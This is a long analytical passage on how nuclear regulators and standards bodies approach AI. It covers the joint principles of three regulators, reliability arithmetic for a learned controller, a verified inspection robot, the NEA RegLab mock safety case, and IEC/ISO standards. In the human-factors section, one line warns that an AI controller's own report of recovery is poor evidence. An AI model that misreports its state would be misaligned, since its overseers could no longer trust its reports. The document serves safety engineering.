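The three regulators start from the principle that a plant should use the simplest technology suitable for the job, because engineers can analyse its failures more completely. This sometimes rules out AI. When it doesn't, they suggest a gap analysis. Their example is an AI system that advises control room staff. No standard covers such a system, but there are standards for control rooms, safety software and safety classification. The operator works out which parts apply, identifies what they don't cover because the system uses AI, and adds a safeguard for each gap. The safeguard can be another AI technique that helps reveal how the system might fail, or conventional equipment that existing standards fully cover. Conventional equipment is usually the more convincing choice, since a second AI technique would need assurance of its own.

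The regulators also consider benefits. A machine that takes over work in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material, reduces the workers' radiation dose. Its failures may be tolerable if the risk that they will damage the cabinet is negligible compared with that benefit.

On human factors, the regulators point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits behind their controls and compare instruments when a reading looks wrong. Many AI systems give them no comparable way to check an answer. Designers should therefore decide how an operator will recognise the need to intervene, how the operator will take control, and when control may return to the AI. The last step is easy to neglect, and an AI controller's own report that it has recovered is poor evidence that it has. The regulators also expect AI to affect operator licensing, since a person may not be responsible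 for the AI's decisions, and suggest keeping minimum qualifications for jobs that AI supports.

For the life cycle, the regulators distinguish data drift from model drift. In data drift, the plant's data stops resembling the original data, perhaps because someone has replaced a sensor. In model drift, the relationship the model learned no longer holds. For example, the same vibration might indicate a different fault after a pump overhaul. The regulators recommend continuous automated monitoring for both. A monitor that examines only the inputs can detect data drift, but detecting model drift requires comparing the model's answers with what happened.

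Moving a model to a new task creates similar problems. The regulators give the example of a plant taking a camera system trained to detect fires in an auxiliary building with no safety role and installing it in a room of safety equipment. The American crack-detection network that failed on an unfamiliar pipe section shows that such a transfer can go badly wrong.

The three regulators do not insist on freezing a model before use, although ENIQ does in its guidance for inspection software. This gap is significant because, as Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) explains, the developer of a system that keeps learning would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases.

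The regulators want documentation that users, developers and regulators can all understand, including an account of how the AI may fail. They write that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that for most AI systems testing alone cannot give significant assurance. This is too pessimistic for a frozen component that testers can put through thousands of representative demands. Testers usually cannot run that many for rare accidents, so it makes sense to get the necessary reliability from the surrounding system, as the regulators suggest.

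The regulators write that nuclear-specific standards for designing and justifying AI "do not currently provide sufficient assurance in high consequence applications", and they thought it unlikely that AI-specific consensus standards for the nuclear industry would arrive soon. In the meantime, they recommend starting from existing nuclear standards. Their annex lists dozens of standards and guidance documents, hardly any of which deal with AI.

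### Separating a learned controller from the protection system

The regulators recommend an architecture that limits an AI system's inputs and outputs with conventional software, isolates it from other systems, monitors it, and divides it into modules so that engineers can locate faults. Isolation alone is not enough, as an example from their paper shows. An AI system analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and each stop can shut down the reactor. As a result, the protection system has to operate more often, even though the AI is not connected to it.

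A hypothetical controller for the water supply to a steam generator shows how to calculate the effect. Let d be the number of times per year that the controller lets conditions deteriorate far enough to trigger the protection system, and let q be that system's probability of failure on demand. If the two systems fail independently, the expected number of unprotected events per year is:

d × q

Suppose a conventional controller triggers the protection system 0.1 times a year, and the probability q that the protection system fails when triggered is 1 in 10,000. The plant would then have, on average, one unprotected event from this cause every 100,000 years. If a learned controller triggered the protection system once a year instead, there would be one every 10,000 years, ten times as many, even though the protection system is just as reliable.

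The plant could compensate with a protection system that fails only once in 100,000 demands, but that is at the far end of the range that SSG-39 normally allows. It would be easier to add a simple conventional controller that takes over before conditions reach the shutdown limit. If it succeeds nine times out of ten, it brings the demand rate back to 0.1 a year. Demonstrating that success rate at 95 per cent confidence requires 29 failure-free tests, compared with about 300,000 for the better protection system.

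The designers also need evidence for d, the rate at which the learned controller triggers the protection system. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that d is below 0.1 times a year would take about 30 years of representative operation without a shutdown demand. Showing that it is below once a year would take about three years. A cautious designer could therefore assume the higher rate at first and check whether the rest of the plant can cope with it.

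Shared sensors would invalidate the multiplication. Suppose the learned controller and the protection system use the same water-level sensors, and a calibration error makes them read too high. The controller reduces the flow of water, and the protection system does not act because it receives the same reading. If one demand in 100 has such a cause, and the protection system fails each time, those demands alone produce one unprotected event in 100 years, compared with the one in 10,000 years that the multiplication gave.

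Separate sensors do not guarantee independence either. Engineers estimate q for the events they expect, but a learned controller might bring the plant into an unusual combination of pressure, temperature and water level for which nobody has tested the protection system. In that case, q could be higher than 1 in 10,000. Limits on the controller's outputs reduce this risk by keeping the plant closer to conditions engineers have analysed.

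### A formally verified inspection robot

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) relates the principles to a model of a wheeled robot that visits four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures the radiation at each. A piece of conventional logic, called a safety wrapper, checks commands before they reach the motors. It slows the robot when radiation exceeds one threshold and stops it when radiation exceeds a higher one. In both cases, it blocks commands from the operator and the navigation software.

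The team described the wrapper as a set of states, with rules for moving between them. A model checker, a program that examines every state the model can reach, found 209 states. It confirmed that the wrapper always responds the same way to the same events and can never get stuck. A second model added assumed probabilities. Each move has a 1 per cent chance of taking the robot into a forbidden zone. After a successful move, there is an 8 per cent chance of a warning-level radiation reading and a 2 per cent chance of a critical one. The team could use this model to calculate, for instance, how likely the robot is to finish its patrol.

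Their software tool then turns results from the second model into part of an assurance case, a more general term for a safety case. When someone changes the properties to be checked, the tool runs the model again and rewrites the corresponding part of the argument. This is useful because engineers usually maintain safety cases by hand, which is expensive and prone to error. The team still has to link results from the first model by hand.

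Automation can also copy a mistake into the argument. The team describes one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always switches the robot to slow mode. The published formula instead requires that every patrol at some point has warning-level radiation while the robot is in slow mode. With the team's probabilities, about 63 per cent of patrols finish without any raised reading ((0.99 × 0.90)⁴ ≈ 0.63), so the formula is false for the model however well the wrapper works. Someone still has to check that each formula expresses the claim beside it.

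Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that their design follows the regulators' principles. The comparison is convincing for the architecture, because the wrapper is a separate module that limits what the rest of the software can do, but less convincing for the grid. They assign the robot's normal, slow and stopped modes to regions 2, 3 and 4, treating these regions as steps of increasing autonomy and consequence. But region 3 involves less autonomy than region 2 and relies on people to check outputs before use, whereas the wrapper ignores the operator in slow mode.

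The study shows that the conventional logic around an autonomous machine can be small enough to verify exhaustively, but neither model includes a learned component. The team leaves learned components for future work, along with monitoring during operation and most of the tools for handling later changes. These are the areas where the regulators' principles most need a worked example.

### Whether existing principles are enough

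Matt Dennis of the NRC, one of the paper's principal authors, defended the use of existing principles at a public event in February 2025, calling them "a perfect starting point" for anyone considering AI for a regulated function in the near term, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). He also said that US regulations were flexible enough to adapt to AI, a conclusion the NRC had reached after reviewing its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides.

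*Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), reports a similar view of the British system. It describes a seven-month project in which regulators and plant operators discussed using AI to read X-ray images of welds and to characterise nuclear waste. The participants found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing regulation, although they had limited information and ONR did not adopt the finding as a formal position. British law mostly sets goals and lets the operator choose how to meet them. ONR argues that this suits new technology better than detailed rules, which take time to catch up. There is also a good technical reason for optimism, since independent layers of protection can work whether the first layer fails because of a programming error or poor training data.

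A regulator must decide whether the evidence in a licence application is sufficient. Adelard argues that regulators must break principles down into specific claims and identify the evidence for each one. It also warns that principles can conflict, and that a system that meets all of them may still be unsafe. In an earlier review for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (2021), Adelard found the British safety principles strong but concluded that the accompanying guidance needed interpretation before anyone could apply it meaningfully to AI.

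The learned water controller follows the joint principles because it has limits on its outputs, a separate protection system, continuous monitoring and trained operators. A regulator reviewing an application to install it would still have to decide whether one shutdown demand a year is acceptable, whether simulated operation counts as evidence for that figure, and how much drift should force a return to conventional control. Two regulators could apply the principles correctly and disagree on all three questions, so the applicant could not predict either decision from the paper.

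Nextgov reports that Dennis found it harder to say how applicants should demonstrate qualities such as explainability, and noted that there were few consensus standards. The NRC was considering what applicants would need to show, and whether to put it in a single guide. ONR expects that, in the near term, each application will probably need its own evidence framework. For the weld images, the developers could adopt the industry's usual target of 90 per cent detection at 95 per cent confidence. For waste sludge, where software judges how runny the material is from video of falling drops, the preliminary target was a correct answer for at least two drops in every set of three, and the joint principles do not establish whether that is good enough.

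The principles come closest to being sufficient when conventional equipment provides the safety, because regulators already have criteria for it, but they are not sufficient when safety depends on the learned component. ONR's summary of its 2026 research supports this distinction. Researchers had not found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but there were signs that a suitable architecture could make some systems containing AI demonstrably safe.

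### Joint work since 2024

In December 2024 the three regulators were considering a second joint paper on AI. Churchill, of the Canadian regulator, listed possible subjects: digital twins (computer models of a real plant), drones and robotics, remote operation, and security. The paper would also have explained how the regulators remained aligned. It does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The NRC's web page on international AI work, which it reviewed in November 2026, lists only the 2024 paper from this group.

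The same regulators have cooperated more closely on reactor designs. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *International Collaboration on New Reactor Designs* (2026) describes a March 2024 memorandum under which they share technical assessments of small and advanced reactors. American and Canadian work on one such design, the BWRX-300, helped the British review. The three regulators are also clarifying what evidence suppliers must provide to show that a plant's digital control platforms are sufficiently diverse. This work could eventually help with learned components, whose backup systems raise the same question of diversity.

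Under the memorandum, each country still makes its own decisions. In September 2025, the British and American regulators went further by agreeing to lead on different parts of a design review and to recognise each other's assessments, while keeping enough checks to decide independently. Neither agreement is specifically about AI, but if a supplier included a machine-learning component in a new reactor design, the two regulators might have to assess it together before agreeing on any criteria for AI.

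France and Germany have not joined the Canadian, British and American group, but the French regulator ASNR and the German expert organisation GRS are working with the NRC on software that processes written language. Each organisation is contributing a case study, and the NRC's case study analyses written reports of events at nuclear plants. The three organisations plan a paper describing a reusable method for introducing and evaluating such tools in regulatory work. The method is more practical than a list of principles, but it would not show a supplier how to justify a machine-learning component in a reactor. ONR chairs a Nuclear Energy Agency group that planned a March 2026 workshop on regulators' own use of AI and a brochure by the end of the year.

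The British regulator, ONR, also connects this work with the IAEA's. It chaired the IAEA's working group on AI safety in 2024, according to Churchill, and reports that it has worked on the IAEA's planned technical document on safety and security.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's RegLab project includes a wider group of countries. The agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists supporting organisations from France, Japan, South Korea and Spain alongside the three regulators, but none from Germany. The project's participants took a more concrete approach than the joint paper, working through a mock safety case for a particular use of AI.

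## The Nuclear Energy Agency's mock safety case for AI monitoring

In a regulatory sandbox, also called a regulatory laboratory, regulators, plant operators and developers discuss a new technology before anyone applies to use it. ONR's *Innovation pathways* describes it as a safe environment outside normal regulatory interactions. Participants take a realistic use of the technology, draft parts of the safety case it would need, and look for missing evidence. The regulators do not approve anything, and in Britain a separate team would assess any later application.

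### The British pilot

ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste and discharges in England, ran the first such exercise. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) calls it the world's first sandbox in nuclear regulation. The full account, ONR and Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, describes an eight-month project. A nuclear industry forum paid Adelard to write the mock cases and lead the discussions.

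The organisers had planned to develop each case in increasing detail over three workshops, but worried that serious problems would surface only near the end. They instead held a short "sprint" workshop to pick out the hardest questions, then longer sessions on four topics for each application. Groups of about 15 people worked best.

Adelard's mock case started from the claim that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Three further claims supported it:

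- The requirements are sufficiently defined.
- The system meets them initially.
- The system will meet them in the future.

A side claim was that a system that meets its requirements is acceptable. This structure also works for conventional software, but for a learned component, incomplete requirements can undermine the first claim and drift can undermine the third.

The first application used AI to help find defects in plant structures. Human inspectors detect about 90 per cent of such defects. The AI could be an adviser, which would recommend places to inspect, or a supervisor, which could also decide that some places need no inspection. Participants wanted plants to start with the advisory role, on equipment with no safety significance. They suggested that when a panel of engineers makes the decision, one member should represent the AI's output. ONR thought it would be difficult to use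 machine learning as a primary argument in a safety case for the most safety-significant structures.

The second application was a robot that handles highly radioactive material inside a glovebox. In one version, a technician moves the arms remotely while the AI gives feedback through the controls to prevent collisions. In the other, the robot works by itself and a person supervises from a distance. The main hazard is a leak, which an arm could cause by breaking the enclosure.

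### Assuming that the AI has failed

The participants did not think anyone could yet put a reliability figure on an AI component, and they feared that such figures would encourage the wrong behaviour. They recommended setting the AI's probability of failure to 1 in the safety case where a failure could have significant consequences. For the glovebox, this means assuming that the arm will hit the wall. The key change, in their view, was therefore to make the enclosure strong enough to withstand any force a faulty arm might exert.

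This rule is simple and avoids an argument about statistics, but it prevents the safety case from taking any credit for the AI. Read strictly, it still allows an adviser that suggests extra inspections, because the plant carries out its normal ones anyway. It leaves little reason to use a supervisor that cancels inspections, because the operator would have to show that the plant stays safe even if every cancellation is wrong. ONR and the Environment Agency intended the rule to apply only until better ways of assessing uncertainty exist.

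The other main recommendations were more conventional. Operators should compare AI with traditional alternatives, introduce it in phases and analyse the hazards of each way of using it. If they move a model to a new task, they should presume that its old training data is inadequate until they show otherwise. Developers should lock the algorithm, because the participants thought a continuously learning system was unlikely to be justifiable for any safety-related operation. The four hardest topics also differed greatly between the two applications, which the regulators took as a reason to prefer flexible principles to prescriptive rules.

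### A monitor for a whole plant

The British work led to an international pilot in November 2024, whose participants included the Canadian and American regulators, the IAEA and EPRI. The pilot examined how people should stay involved in decisions when AI plans maintenance by itself or writes safety documents (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025, *International Regulatory Sandbox*). The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) then set up a longer programme, which runs from March 2025 to August 2027 and has four cycles, each on a different topic (OECD NEA, *International RegLab Project*).

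The first cycle ran from August to October 2025. It ended with a two-day workshop in Toronto for about 30 regulators, licence holders, vendors and technologists from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The hypothetical system would read live data from a large number of sensors and look for behaviour that deviates "from expected operational norms", as OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* puts it. The system had four aims, and a missed fault would matter more for some than for others:

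| Aim of the monitor | What a missed fault could mean |
|---|---|
| Detect plant faults early | Staff get no early warning, but the existing alarms still work |
| Understand and manage changing plant risk | Staff may take equipment out of service at a bad moment |
| Schedule maintenance according to risk | A worn part may stay in use longer than under the old schedule |
| Justify operating closer to the plant's limits | The plant has less margin left to absorb the fault |

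For the first aim, the monitor adds a layer of protection. For the last two, the plant gives something up because it has the monitor, so it needs much better evidence that the monitor works.

Participants first stated the problem and the opportunity, developed that statement into the use case, and then wrote a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards (the checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons) and environmental protection. They examined the case in depth and revised it over two workshops. Under the British structure, the first claim about the monitor would need a definition of "inconsistency" that separates a failing valve from an unusual but harmless way of running the plant. The second would need proof that the monitor detects the failing valve, and the third would need proof that it will still do so after the next refuelling.

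The pilot's advice to put a failed AI system into a safe state is also harder to follow for a monitor than for a robot, which can stop moving. A failed monitor may be silent, just as it would be if the plant were healthy, so it needs a separate signal to show that it is running, and staff need a procedure for returning to their old checks.

### Where participants agreed and where they got stuck

The participants agreed that such a monitor could give earlier warning, improve safety margins and reduce costs. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, they also agreed that AI should "show its working" through justifications that others can measure and audit, but that explainability alone is not enough where the safety consequences are high. One technical reason is that an explanation can help an engineer see which readings triggered an alarm, but if the monitor misses a fault, there is no alarm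 to explain.

The aim of operating closer to the limits was the hardest test. Participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers, and ANS reports that one option was hybrid modelling, in which fixed rules or a physics model corroborate the AI's output. The share of faults missed depends heavily on how the two are combined. Suppose the AI misses 10 per cent of faults and the physics model 20 per cent, independently of each other. If either can raise the alarm alone, the combination misses 2 per cent. If the physics model has to confirm every alarm, the combination misses 28 per cent, because a fault goes undetected whenever either one misses it. Confirmation reduces false alarms, but operating closer to the limits mainly requires fewer missed faults.

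Hybrid modelling also leaves a dilemma unresolved. If the conventional layer can justify the smaller margin by itself, the plant doesn't need the AI for its safety case. If it can't, the claim depends partly on the AI, and someone must show how reliable the AI is. The participants did not solve this problem and concluded that technical justification remained a challenge.

Legal responsibility was another open problem. The participants saw benefits in giving regulators live access to plant data, but worried that this could shift responsibility or change what people expect of a regulator. For example, a regulator might see a warning an hour before the operator acts on it. The operator would still be responsible for safety, but after an accident people would ask why the regulator had not contacted the operator.

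The participants were more optimistic about standards for AI decisions. For decades, the nuclear industry has studied how control room staff make decisions, and the participants thought this knowledge could be a basis for what to expect of AI. It should help decide, for example, when an AI ought to ask for a second opinion. It is less useful for predicting errors, since a neural network can fail on inputs that no trained operator would misread.

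### Data assurance

Data assurance means showing that the data behind a learned component is good enough to support the claim that depends on it. The participants called it critical to any safety case that relies on AI, and stressed that the data must be accurate, well managed and representative, not just plentiful. The IAEA's advice on which data suits training and which suits testing is consistent with this.

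A large dataset can mislead if it contains few or no faults. A hypothetical monitor that checks 1,000 signals once a minute makes 1.44 million checks a day. At a false alarm rate of one in a million checks, the crew would get about three false alarms every two days. The plant can measure that rate easily because normal operation supplies millions of examples. But the same records may not include a single leaking steam generator tube, in which case they give no direct evidence that the monitor would detect one.

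According to ANS, the participants suggested three safeguards: independent verification of data, traceability with audits, and tight boundaries that keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on. Verification matters because "normal" records can contain unnoticed faults. If a temperature sensor read two degrees low throughout the year of data collection, the monitor will learn the low readings as normal and may raise an alarm when someone repairs the sensor. Comparing the data with calibration records could reveal the error. Traceability then lets the developer find every model trained on those readings.

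Tight boundaries are awkward here because the monitor is meant to detect data that does not look like its training data. A rule that switched it off whenever readings looked unfamiliar would also switch it off during many real faults. A better boundary would depend on things the operators know independently, such as the reactor's power level and which pumps are running. The monitor has been tested at full power but not during start-up, so it could run at full power and stay off during start-up.

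The data problems are clearer in Britain's second sandbox, which ended in March 2026, because its applications were more detailed. The Office for Nuclear Regulation reports that the developers in the project on X-ray images of welds trained and tested their models only on images with defects. Such a test can measure how many defects the software finds, but not how often it flags a sound weld as defective.

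In the proposed workflow, a radiographer would review every film that the software flagged as showing a defect that needs action, but only a sample of the films it cleared. Suppose 20 welds in 1,000 have serious defects and the software finds 18, which meets the project's target of 90 per cent. If it raises no false alarms, the two missed defects are among 982 cleared films. A radiographer who checks a random 5 per cent of those has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two. The plant would therefore need some other protection against leaks.

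A waste-sorting application raised a similar issue. Operators currently sort items by eye and with gamma detectors, and have put no waste in the wrong category. The AI, which would replace the visual step, detected about 80 per cent of the items it was supposed to find. A gamma detector would then check the items the AI had picked out. If it measured only those, it could correct false identifications but would not find the items the AI had missed.

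Plant operators may also struggle to get the evidence they need from suppliers. ONR notes that intellectual property disputes may arise when an operator asks a supplier for evidence about its model or training data, while the operator remains legally accountable. A buyer who wants traceable data should therefore make it a contract requirement before choosing the product.

### How much the agreement proves

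The Toronto exercise is fairly good evidence about which problems specialists in these seven countries consider important. Some of the agreement is more convincing because it went against participants' interests. Vendors would benefit if a good explanation were enough to satisfy a regulator, but the group that included them concluded it was not.

The mock safety case is much weaker evidence that the countries would make the same decisions. No licence was at stake and no real system was tested, so nobody had to set a limit on missed faults. It is easier to agree that data should be representative than to agree on whether a particular data set is. The seven countries did not include China, Russia or India.

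The exercise also does not independently confirm the earlier ones. ONR took part in all of them and used the British pilot's findings in developing the three-regulator principles. ONR and the Environment Agency thank the Canadian and American regulators, the IAEA and the NEA for contributing to that pilot. Organisations that have discussed the subject together for years can be expected to reach similar conclusions about defence in depth.

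Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had three years' experience with sandboxes, warned the organisers of the pilot that many applications fail, but neither British nuclear sandbox rejected an application outright. A harder test would give several regulators the same complete case, with real data and a few deliberate flaws, and have each write its decision before seeing the others'. This would show whether they apply the same standard and whether they find the flaws.

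### Working groups and later cycles

To fill the gaps, the first cycle's participants recommended working groups to write good practice guidance for an AI nuclear assurance framework. The NEA lists five priorities:

- standards for verification and validation of AI
- practical boundaries for its use
- ways to manage the remaining risks through defence in depth
- training for AI developers and nuclear staff
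- common categories and descriptions for data

Plants cannot pool their records without the last item. If one plant records a pump's peak vibration and another its average, a model trained on both may flag the difference as a fault. The first item would do the most to make approvals predictable, provided the standards specify how much evidence is enough. ANS adds that the guidance could cover uncertainty and the safe operating envelope of an AI system.

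The working groups do not appear to exist yet. The NEA had apparently announced none by early December 2026, about eight months after the recommendation became public. RegLab cannot impose its findings, and its members can only take them to national and international technical committees. The NEA has a Working Group on New Technologies, but describes it as a forum where regulators and their technical advisers exchange experience. The NEA's *Advancing regulatory readiness through AIxpertise project* reports that speakers at a panel for another of the agency's projects called for internationally coordinated benchmarks and best practice. That project might produce useful test material, but it is separate from the proposed groups.

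The second cycle moved from AI that detects problems to AI that decides what to do about them. OECD NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) describes a meeting of about 40 people from eight countries in Jeju, South Korea, in May 2026. They considered AI agents that would optimise equipment reliability and plan maintenance within two established American industry processes, either under human supervision or fully autonomously. An agent that postpones a pump's service has the same power as the supervisor in the British pilot, so the participants again had to consider how a plant could rely on a component whose reliability nobody can yet state. The NEA promised a public report, which does not seem to have appeared by early December. It planned a third cycle, on remote operation, as a series of online workshops in late 2026.

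## IEC and ISO documents on AI in safety functions

The participants in the Nuclear Energy Agency's exercise wanted standards for verifying and validating AI, which only technical committees can write. Subcommittee 45A (SC 45A) of the IEC writes standards for instrumentation, control and electrical power in nuclear facilities. A joint committee of the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards on AI for all industries. As of early December 2026, neither committee seems to have published requirements for a learned component in a nuclear safety function.

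### How the IAEA and the IEC divide the work

The IAEA's member states agree on principles and recommendations, and the IEC's national committees work out the engineering detail. For example, the IAEA's SSG-39 has seven paragraphs on software tools, while IEC 60880 has a whole chapter. Under an agreement between the two organisations, SC 45A's standards implement IAEA principles and use IAEA terms, according to IEC's *SC 45A*.

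SC 45A also influences the IAEA by reviewing and commenting on its drafts, which is one of the subcommittee's strategic tasks. This keeps the two sets of documents consistent and lets the subcommittee see where industry will need a detailed standard. Its remit explicitly includes AI, so if the IAEA revises SSG-39 to cover learned components, SC 45A can comment on the draft and start work on a matching standard before the guide is final.

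The two bodies treat definitions in a similar way. IEC's *Nuclear facilities* (2025), which explains how the SC 45A standards fit together, says that the subcommittee uses an IAEA definition if it is satisfactory and adds a note to it if it is nearly satisfactory. Otherwise, SC 45A writes its own definition and proposes that the IAEA change its version.

### The 2023 report on nuclear AI

IEC's *Nuclear facilities* (IEC TR 63468, 2023) was the first SC 45A document of its kind on AI. The technical report lists eight possible uses in the subcommittee's field: virtual sensors (which estimate a quantity from other measurements), intelligent control, ageing management, preventive maintenance, anomaly detection, decision support, computer security and human factors engineering. An annex covers uses outside that field, such as monitoring concrete and identifying accidents. The annex also includes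 predicting the margin to overheating, which the hypothetical Network A computes, but only as a task for reactor designers. The report covers verification and validation of AI in less than one of its 44 pages.

Most of the definitions come from a general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, which defines an AI system as any engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts or decisions for objectives that people have set. Read literally, this definition includes the conventional rule that shuts down a reactor when two of four sensors show that the pressure is too high. The same vocabulary defines machine learning as using computation to adjust a model's parameters so that its behaviour reflects data or experience. That definition would be a better trigger for extra requirements because it excludes the conventional rule.

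The document concentrated on uses unrelated to safety because the technology was still changing and nuclear regulators had no established framework for it. It did not exclude safety uses where the technology and the rules permit them. The following year, the Canadian, British and American regulators wrote that nuclear standards did not yet provide enough assurance for AI in high-consequence uses.

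The rest of the document proposes a three-tiered structure for nuclear AI standards and discusses which to develop first. It also recommends a new working group, because AI affects the work of almost every existing one. A virtual sensor, for instance, could concern the experts on sensors, software and control rooms.

SC 45A has since formed the group. *Artificial intelligence for nuclear facilities*, a page from the German standards body DIN, lists it as Working Group 12. The only later SC 45A project on AI that is publicly visible is a proposed technical specification on explainability, described in *New Work Item Proposal*, a consultation page from the British standards body BSI. The proposal's supporters argue that general explainability standards assume a different life cycle from the one in nuclear standards.

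A technical specification can contain requirements, so this would go further than the 2023 report. But the proposal excludes instrumentation and control systems important to safety, and every aspect of AI performance except explainability. The specification would not, then, help a supplier show that a learned component in a protection system works. It is unclear whether the national committees approved the project, and the specification does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

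### Sorting AI by role and by available methods

The joint AI committee's technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in functional safety, the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it.

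They sort AI first by its role, which they call the usage level. The nuclear examples in this table are hypothetical:

| Level | Role of the AI | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network that triggers a shutdown |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, without automatic decisions | A network that looks for faults in the shutdown electronics |
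| B1 | Used only to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes shutdown software |
| B2 | Used only to develop a safety function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that writes software for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A controller that changes how often the reactor must shut down |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of separation and control | A search tool for office documents |

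The drafters then sort the technology into three classes, according to whether engineers have methods to assure it:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and no known methods fill the gap.

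Parts of the same component can fall into different classes. The code library that performs a neural network's multiplications may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

At level D, existing safety concepts are enough for all three classes. At the other levels, they are enough only for Class I. A Class II component at those levels needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which its developer must work out. For Class III, according to the document, no suitable set was known at the time of drafting. The document also allows a component to keep learning in operation only at level D.

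The second axis measures how much assurance a developer can provide, which the three regulators' grid leaves out. Network A would be at level A1, the most demanding. But TR 5469 considers AI compatible with functional safety requirements where a well-understood scientific relationship makes the model transparent and sufficiently complete. Network A approximates a known formula, so it might qualify as Class I or II.

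The boundary between Classes II and III is less helpful because it depends on whether additional methods can reduce the risk enough, which a supplier and a regulator are likely to dispute. Two assessors could reasonably put the same network in different classes.

### The learned water controller

Under this scheme, the hypothetical learned controller for a steam generator's water supply belongs at level C. It is not part of the protection system, so levels A1 and A2 do not apply. But it can let the water level fall until the protection system has to act, and TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system. Isolating the controller's electronics does not qualify it for level D, because it can still cause these demands.

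Level C includes AI whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. The controller fits that description poorly if it causes shutdown demands more often than the plant's safety analysis assumes, unless a simple backup controller brings the rate back down.

The rule that limits how far the controller can move a valve is conventional software, so it can be Class I. The network is probably Class II, because its developer cannot trace requirements to individual parameters but can specify how the water level must behave and test this on a simulator.

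The developer now has to work out the "appropriate set of requirements". TR 5469 helps by linking the test data to the plant's hazard analysis. Suppose that analysis identifies eight disturbances, such as a failed pump, a stuck valve and a false level reading. The developer then checks four things:

- The data includes all eight disturbances.
- It covers the reasonable variations of each, such as a pump failing at full power and at half power.
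- It is large and diverse enough to cover the states the system can reach.
- The results remain stable under small expected variations, such as sensor noise.

The amount of data depends partly on the risk reduction needed. If the controller has to handle 99 per cent of disturbances of each type without causing a shutdown demand, showing this with 95 per cent confidence requires 299 independent, failure-free runs per type, or 2,392 for all eight types. One simulator could complete them in about 17 days at ten minutes per run. Retraining the controller would mean repeating them all. The runs would not cover any type of disturbance that the hazard analysis had missed.

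The developer might rely on operators to supervise the controller, but operators can override it by mistake. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not know about black ice and takes over from an autonomous car because its caution makes no sense to them. An operator could do the same with a controller that was reducing the water flow for a good reason.

### From a report to a specification

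The controller's supplier cannot comply with TR 5469 or TR 63468, because both are technical reports, and the ISO and IEC rules that IEC cites do not allow a technical report to contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. An IAEA technical report, by contrast, can recommend a practice. The supplier can say that it used TR 5469 to classify the controller, and a regulator can then assess the reasoning, but a claim of "compliance with TR 5469" would give the regulator nothing to check. India has published TR 5469 as an Indian Standard, but the content is identical, so it still contains no requirements.

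The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system's failures, and for AI that helps design or verify safety functions. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, developers are meant to use it with the functional safety standards that already apply. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples.

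The committee first planned a single document. That project ended on 6 May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, and the committee registered Part 1 as a new project the same day. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. National bodies can still change a committee draft substantially. None of the three parts seems to have been published by early December 2026.

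Once Part 1 is available, the supplier will be able to claim that the controller meets specific requirements, and an assessor will be able to test that claim. A nuclear regulator would still have to decide whether meeting those requirements was enough.

### Borrowing from factories and cars

SC 45A already routinely borrows from general industry standards. IEC 61508 is the basic functional safety standard for industry. Its nuclear counterparts include IEC 61513, which corresponds to its general parts, and IEC 60880, one of several that correspond to its software part. According to IEC, when a generic standard does not quite suit nuclear facilities, the subcommittee writes either guidelines for using it or a nuclear equivalent that follows it as closely as possible.

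There are good reasons to do the same for AI. A neural network can misread unfamiliar data for the same reasons in a car and in a reactor, so nuclear experts would gain little by redeveloping every test method. The nuclear market is also small, and suppliers may not want to assure one product under two unrelated schemes.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, already goes beyond a technical report. Its table of contents shows that it includes requirements for conformity and covers how to apply the car industry's functional safety standard to AI (ISO, 2024). ISO (2026) lists proposals from February 2026 for new parts on definitions and general requirements.

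The main objection is that nuclear safety demands more than IEC 61508 requires. Systems that meet SC 45A's standards generally comply with IEC 61508, but complying with IEC 61508 is not enough to meet SC 45A's standards. The nuclear standards also reflect a deterministic approach, in which designers show that a plant can withstand a specified set of accidents, rather than relying only on estimates of how likely each one is.

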